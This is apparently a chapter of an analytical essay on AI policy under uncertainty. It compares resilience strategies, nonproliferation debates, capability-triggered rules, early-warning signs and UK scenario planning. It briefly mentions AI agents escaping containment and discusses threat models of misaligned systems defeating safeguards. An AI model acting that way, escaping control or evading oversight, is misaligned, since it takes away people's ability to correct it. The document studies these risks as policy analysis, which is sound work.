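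Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change. Robust decision making doesn't require agreement on one forecast, but its results depend on which futures the analysts list. If the minister's analysts had considered delays of up to 12 months instead of 24, the original plan, unchanged, would have succeeded in 59 percent of futures (78 of 132) rather than 35 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities, though a busy minister could easily read them that way.

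The usual defence is to make the list of futures as varied as possible, including ones the policy's opponents expect. This helps, but if the list is wide enough, every affordable policy fails in at least one future. The minister then has to decide which failures to accept, and she probably cannot do that without some view of which are more likely.

A longer list of possible futures also doesn't help much if they all belong to the same category. Thousands of futures in which wireless was ship equipment would not have included broadcasting unless somebody had already thought of it and added it to the model.

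## Policy proposals for AI that allow for more than one category

A government can check each proposed measure against the several categories that people have already suggested for AI. Some measures help under one category and do harm under another. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. To do this, a government might license developers, restrict exports of advanced chips, or ban open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

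Limiting advanced AI to a few companies could help if AI becomes a superintelligence that people struggle to control, because officials can watch a few companies more closely than thousands. If AI is a normal technology, the same limits would give those companies a great deal of power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. Attackers who found a flaw in one model could then exploit it in every product built on that model, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Releasing models openly spreads power and lets more people build defences, but nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous.

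Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two would work. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. Most of these policies aim at *resilience*, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, and they fall into four groups:

- *Resilience of society in general*: protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
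- *Groundwork for defences and policymaking*: research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers, technical experts in government, and international cooperation.
- *Direct protections*: early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reports, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- *Wider access*: open models, more competition, AI tools for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

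They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect these policies to help whatever AI turns out to be. They would also pursue the fourth, but cautiously and ready to change course, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

"No regret" has a looser meaning here than in the minister's decision table. Building capacity was never the best choice in that table, since waiting was better if the technology was ordinary and restriction was better if it was hazardous. A no-regret policy can similarly waste money, or help much less than a restriction would have. Changing course is also difficult for the fourth group, because a government can stop future open releases but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

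### The case against extraordinary intervention

Thompson argued in 2026 that AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" regulations, including ones that stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that May in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it targets harms that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because terrorists might misuse it would meet all three criteria, while a law that paid hospitals to fix their software would meet none.

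Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military confrontation. It has been possible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the main methods are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Limits on access might therefore delay the spread of AI by a few months. For a longer delay, a government would have to license each model and restrict open ones, and it would face the same demands again with the next powerful digital technology.

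Kapoor and Narayanan also point to encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But they acknowledge that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, so the historical record does not always support leaving a technology alone.

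Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest for misuse that defenders can block at a later step. Someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs DNA, equipment and skill, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether or not the customer used AI. The argument is weaker on the value of delay, because they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and a hospital can repair much of its software in a few months.

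Resilience also requires action from many agencies, companies and legislators, while the president alone can issue an order to an AI company. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains why governments have neglected resilience. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. This somewhat weakens their own proposal, because a government that is bad at building resilience will get less protection from it than they hope.

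### Risks that seem speculative or distant

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They do not consider nuclear war speculative, because more observations probably would not resolve the uncertainty about it.

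The AI Futures Project replied that this distinction does not hold. A hidden fact, such as whether a leader already plans an invasion, could also settle a forecast of nuclear war. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter at 40 percent or more.

The group's second objection is that people who set speculative risks aside often act as if they were sure they were safe. It cites an article from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its exponential growth, while the other pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation rested on unproven assumptions. The first school was right, although the AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such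 as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to fund research that would show whether speculative risks are real. They never quite recommended ignoring such risks, a position the AI Futures Project says it inferred. But the research may not be finished when a government has to decide, and anyone who supports open models in the meantime is already accepting some of the risk.

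Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to plan for what comes after the world they describe, since people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project guesses that this implies a gap of 50 to 100 years and argues that even then some preparation would be worthwhile. Its example is antibiotic resistance, which doctors could have slowed decades ago by prescribing less. The precedent works because Alexander Fleming warned about resistance in 1945, when penicillin was new, and people knew what to do about it, whereas nobody in 1780 knew what precautions electricity would need. Preparing for advanced AI is worthwhile to the extent that it resembles preparing for antibiotic resistance, and measures such as protecting whistleblowers do not require foreseeing the details.

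The two camps are closer on nonproliferation than the original dilemma suggests. The AI Futures Project would start with large companies and treaties between countries, rather than ban open models while leaving those companies alone. It thinks this would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. It disagrees more sharply about giving AI to defenders, because it argues that if the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned, neither can be relied on for protection.

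### What the two camps agreed

The AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies", and the two camps' joint statement in Asterisk supports that description. Five of its eleven points are forecasts, including the ones about benchmarks and gradual adoption described earlier. The two camps also agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet and that strong AGI, if somebody built it within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. The other six points concern policy:

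- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people want, so developers need other safeguards that work even if a system is misaligned.
- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers of the most advanced systems should disclose their safety measures and undergo independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
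- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its strengths and dangers by using it.
- A company that secretly achieved very rapid improvements in AI would endanger everyone, and governments should watch for this.

Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed the last point, although they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to prevent such improvements from leading to superintelligence. Monitoring takes little effort, and the same disclosures would be useful for other reasons. They still disagree with the AI Futures Project about the first point, because the Project expects every safeguard except alignment to fail as AI systems become much more capable than people.

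The list contains no restriction on building or releasing models, so it does not resolve the conflict over nonproliferation. It also reflects only two of the proposed categories. Nobody who regards AI mainly as a social technology signed it, and it includes little about who gains power when institutions rely on AI for their information.

### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a strategy that consists largely of measures like these. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, and they want governments to avoid strict regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

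1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to handle them.
3. Governments will have to oversee it in some way, because it will have important military uses.
4. Building the necessary capacity will take years.

The fourth assumption matters most for timing. Waiting preserves a government's options only if the government will be able to use them. It can't restrict a dangerous system next year, for example, if it has no one who can tell which systems are dangerous.

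Winter and Bullock would start with two kinds of disclosure rules. *Transparency* rules make companies publish facts about their models, and *reporting* rules make them give more sensitive facts to an agency in confidence. They describe a reporting rule proposed under President Biden as extremely light, since it would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would then add independent audits, and protection for employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law.

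Governments would also need to hire experts, test AI models themselves and help companies stop foreign spies from stealing the models. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the government funding of its American counterpart. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would leave state AI laws in place until Congress decides what should replace them. They opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal from a bill.

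Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with people who would leave AI to the market. They think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels, and that the American government was right to leave the early internet mostly alone. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock argue that if AI acquires comparable military uses, governments will regulate it anyway, and an unprepared government will do so hastily and badly. Companies could agree on good standards, but they could not force a reckless competitor to follow them.

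This is a good answer to people who want no preparation. However, it relies on the third assumption, which already puts AI partly in the category of weapons. If AI resembles the internet more than nuclear weapons, the case for preparing is weaker, though measures that impose little burden, such as reporting rules, may still be worth having.

The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They say that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify a measure, but that depends on how much it would help. If a programme costs 10 billion dollars and has a 5 percent chance of being useful, the benefit in that case has to exceed 200 billion. The gain from handling a second industrial revolution well could be far larger, but one programme might contribute very little to it. A government that funded a hundred such programmes on this reasoning would spend a trillion dollars,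 some of which it could have used against pandemics or other known dangers.

Officials could also misuse their new powers. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) acknowledges that he can't promise this won't happen. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected politicians and deliberately avoid any large expansion of emergency powers. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that a government might need those powers in a real emergency. A reader of Bullock's article commented that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which makes it harder to build up an expert staff there.

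Most of the capacities they propose are harder to abuse than a power to block products. For example, a team that tests models can't shut down a company by itself. But the strategy becomes more ambitious after incidents. After several AI agents escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of the institute called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about the systems that companies use internally, according to LawAI, the institute's website.

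### Rules triggered by measured capability

A government with all these capacities still has to decide when to use them. It can make part of that decision in advance with what Winter and Bullock call an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law might require a developer to limit who can use a model if the model can break into a well-defended network in a standard test. Legislators who disagree about what kind of technology AI is could all vote for this law, because each expects it to apply only if the danger appears.

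Like a signpost in an adaptive policy, the trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. If the measured capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months to prepare, the trigger should be no higher than:

dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a capability doubles every four months. A government that needs a year to respond has to set its trigger for acting at an eighth of the dangerous level. If it needs two years, the trigger falls to a sixty-fourth, which many harmless systems might reach. A government that had already hired and trained its inspectors might respond in four months, so it could set the trigger at half the dangerous level. Preparation therefore also reduces false alarms.

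The choice of what to measure also matters. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers, because a regulator can update a definition much faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

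The best-known capability triggers are those that companies set for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, less than seven months after it first designated a model "High".

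OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full capabilities. The rule thus affected how OpenAI developed the model and who could use which parts of it, but did not keep Astra off the market. Nobody had to decide first whether Astra was a weapon or a general-purpose technology. However, OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether its own model had met the condition, and chose the response.

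A company can also remove such a rule. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to stop hurts a company most when rivals are close, so companies have the strongest reason to withdraw it when it would matter.

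A law would be harder to withdraw, but a mistaken threshold in it would also be harder to correct. Legislators could address this by setting the duty in law and letting a regulator revise the test in public. Somebody would still have to choose which capabilities to test, and that choice depends partly on how they categorize AI. Someone who sees AI as a weapon would test for hacking, while someone who expects it to improve itself would test its ability to do AI research. It is hard to imagine a laboratory test that would detect the gradual effects on institutions that Farrell and Shalizi expect.

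### Early-warning signs

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes looking for signs that appear before a dangerous capability does, named after the canaries that miners used to detect bad air. Experts first list milestones on the way to some major event, such as AI that could undermine democracy. They then draw arrows from each milestone to the others it would make possible. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows become the early-warning signs.

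Suppose the experts decide that learning from very few examples would help AI to control robots, run scientific experiments and manage long projects, while writing better poetry would help with none of these. Officials should then watch for progress in learning from few examples. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and turn the answers into milestones. They advise against asking researchers directly for milestones towards AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, because this does not draw on the researchers' expertise.

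The method improves on surveys that ask experts for dates because it shows why experts disagree and what to monitor. Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted it to give the public time to debate a technology before companies deploy it. But the warnings are reliable only if the experts understand how capabilities depend on each other. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do almost nothing else, although some early AI researchers had thought that chess at the highest level would require something close to general intelligence. It would be worse if AI reached a dangerous capability by a route the experts had not mapped, because there might be no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone describe their method as a prototype.

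### Testing policies against scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five possible futures that any British government department can use to test its plans. Each scenario assumes a different combination of outcomes for six major uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

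| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption and little growth; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Significant adoption and considerable job losses; many harms escape control |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | An economic boom; people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses; much of the profit goes abroad |
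| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | Strong growth, but severe risks from misaligned systems |

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change. A department might test a plan to retrain 50,000 office workers a year. The plan could be larger than necessary in Slow Burn, but it would probably be far too small in Transformation Economy, where the jobs people were retraining for might disappear before they finished their courses. The department could then make the budget rise automatically with unemployment.

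The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for the scenarios and says they are not predictions. This avoids false precision, but officials may assign likelihoods without noticing. If they give all five scenarios equal attention, they are treating slower progress as twice as likely as take-off, because two scenarios describe slower progress and only one describes take-off.

Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* criticises the wider habit of replacing "probabilistic" thinking with "possibilistic" thinking, in which policymakers imagine unusual outcomes and focus on their impact. It grants that this avoids some errors of judgement but warns that many biases remain. A detailed story can easily seem more likely than it is. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, has a date in its title, but by November 2025 the three of its authors who signed the joint statement had median forecasts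 for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Officials could reduce this problem by using thresholds like those in the minister's decision table. They would then only need to agree on the likelihood of Take-Off if their estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold for an emergency plan.

### How the measures compare

The table compares the main measures across the four categories most often proposed for AI. Many entries are inferences, because most people who proposed these measures had only one or two of the categories in mind.

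| Measure | Normal technology | Social technology | Self-improving agent | Strategic weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, reporting and audits | Help officials to find ordinary harms | Help if they cover how institutions use AI | Essential, if they cover systems used inside laboratories | Help, but some reports must stay secret |
| Experts and testing in government | Make regulation more competent | Need social scientists as well as engineers | Could reveal acceleration early | Help to identify dangerous models |
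| Software repairs, DNA screening and similar defences | Main protection against misuse | Do little about shifts in power | May gain time, but could fail against a superintelligence | Reduce the damage from attacks |
| Support for the free press and workers | Eases disruption | Addresses the main risks directly | Helps little with loss of control | Helps little |
| Open release of models | Increases competition | Spreads control over information | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Arms attackers as well as defenders |
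| Limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI | Concentrate economic power | Concentrate control over information | May help people to keep control | May delay rivals, perhaps by only months |
| Protection of models from theft | Protects trade secrets | Makes little difference | Keeps others from copying a dangerous system | Essential |
| Rules triggered by capability | Cost little if nothing sets them off | Miss gradual effects on institutions | Help if tests detect the danger in time | Work well where tests can measure the threat |
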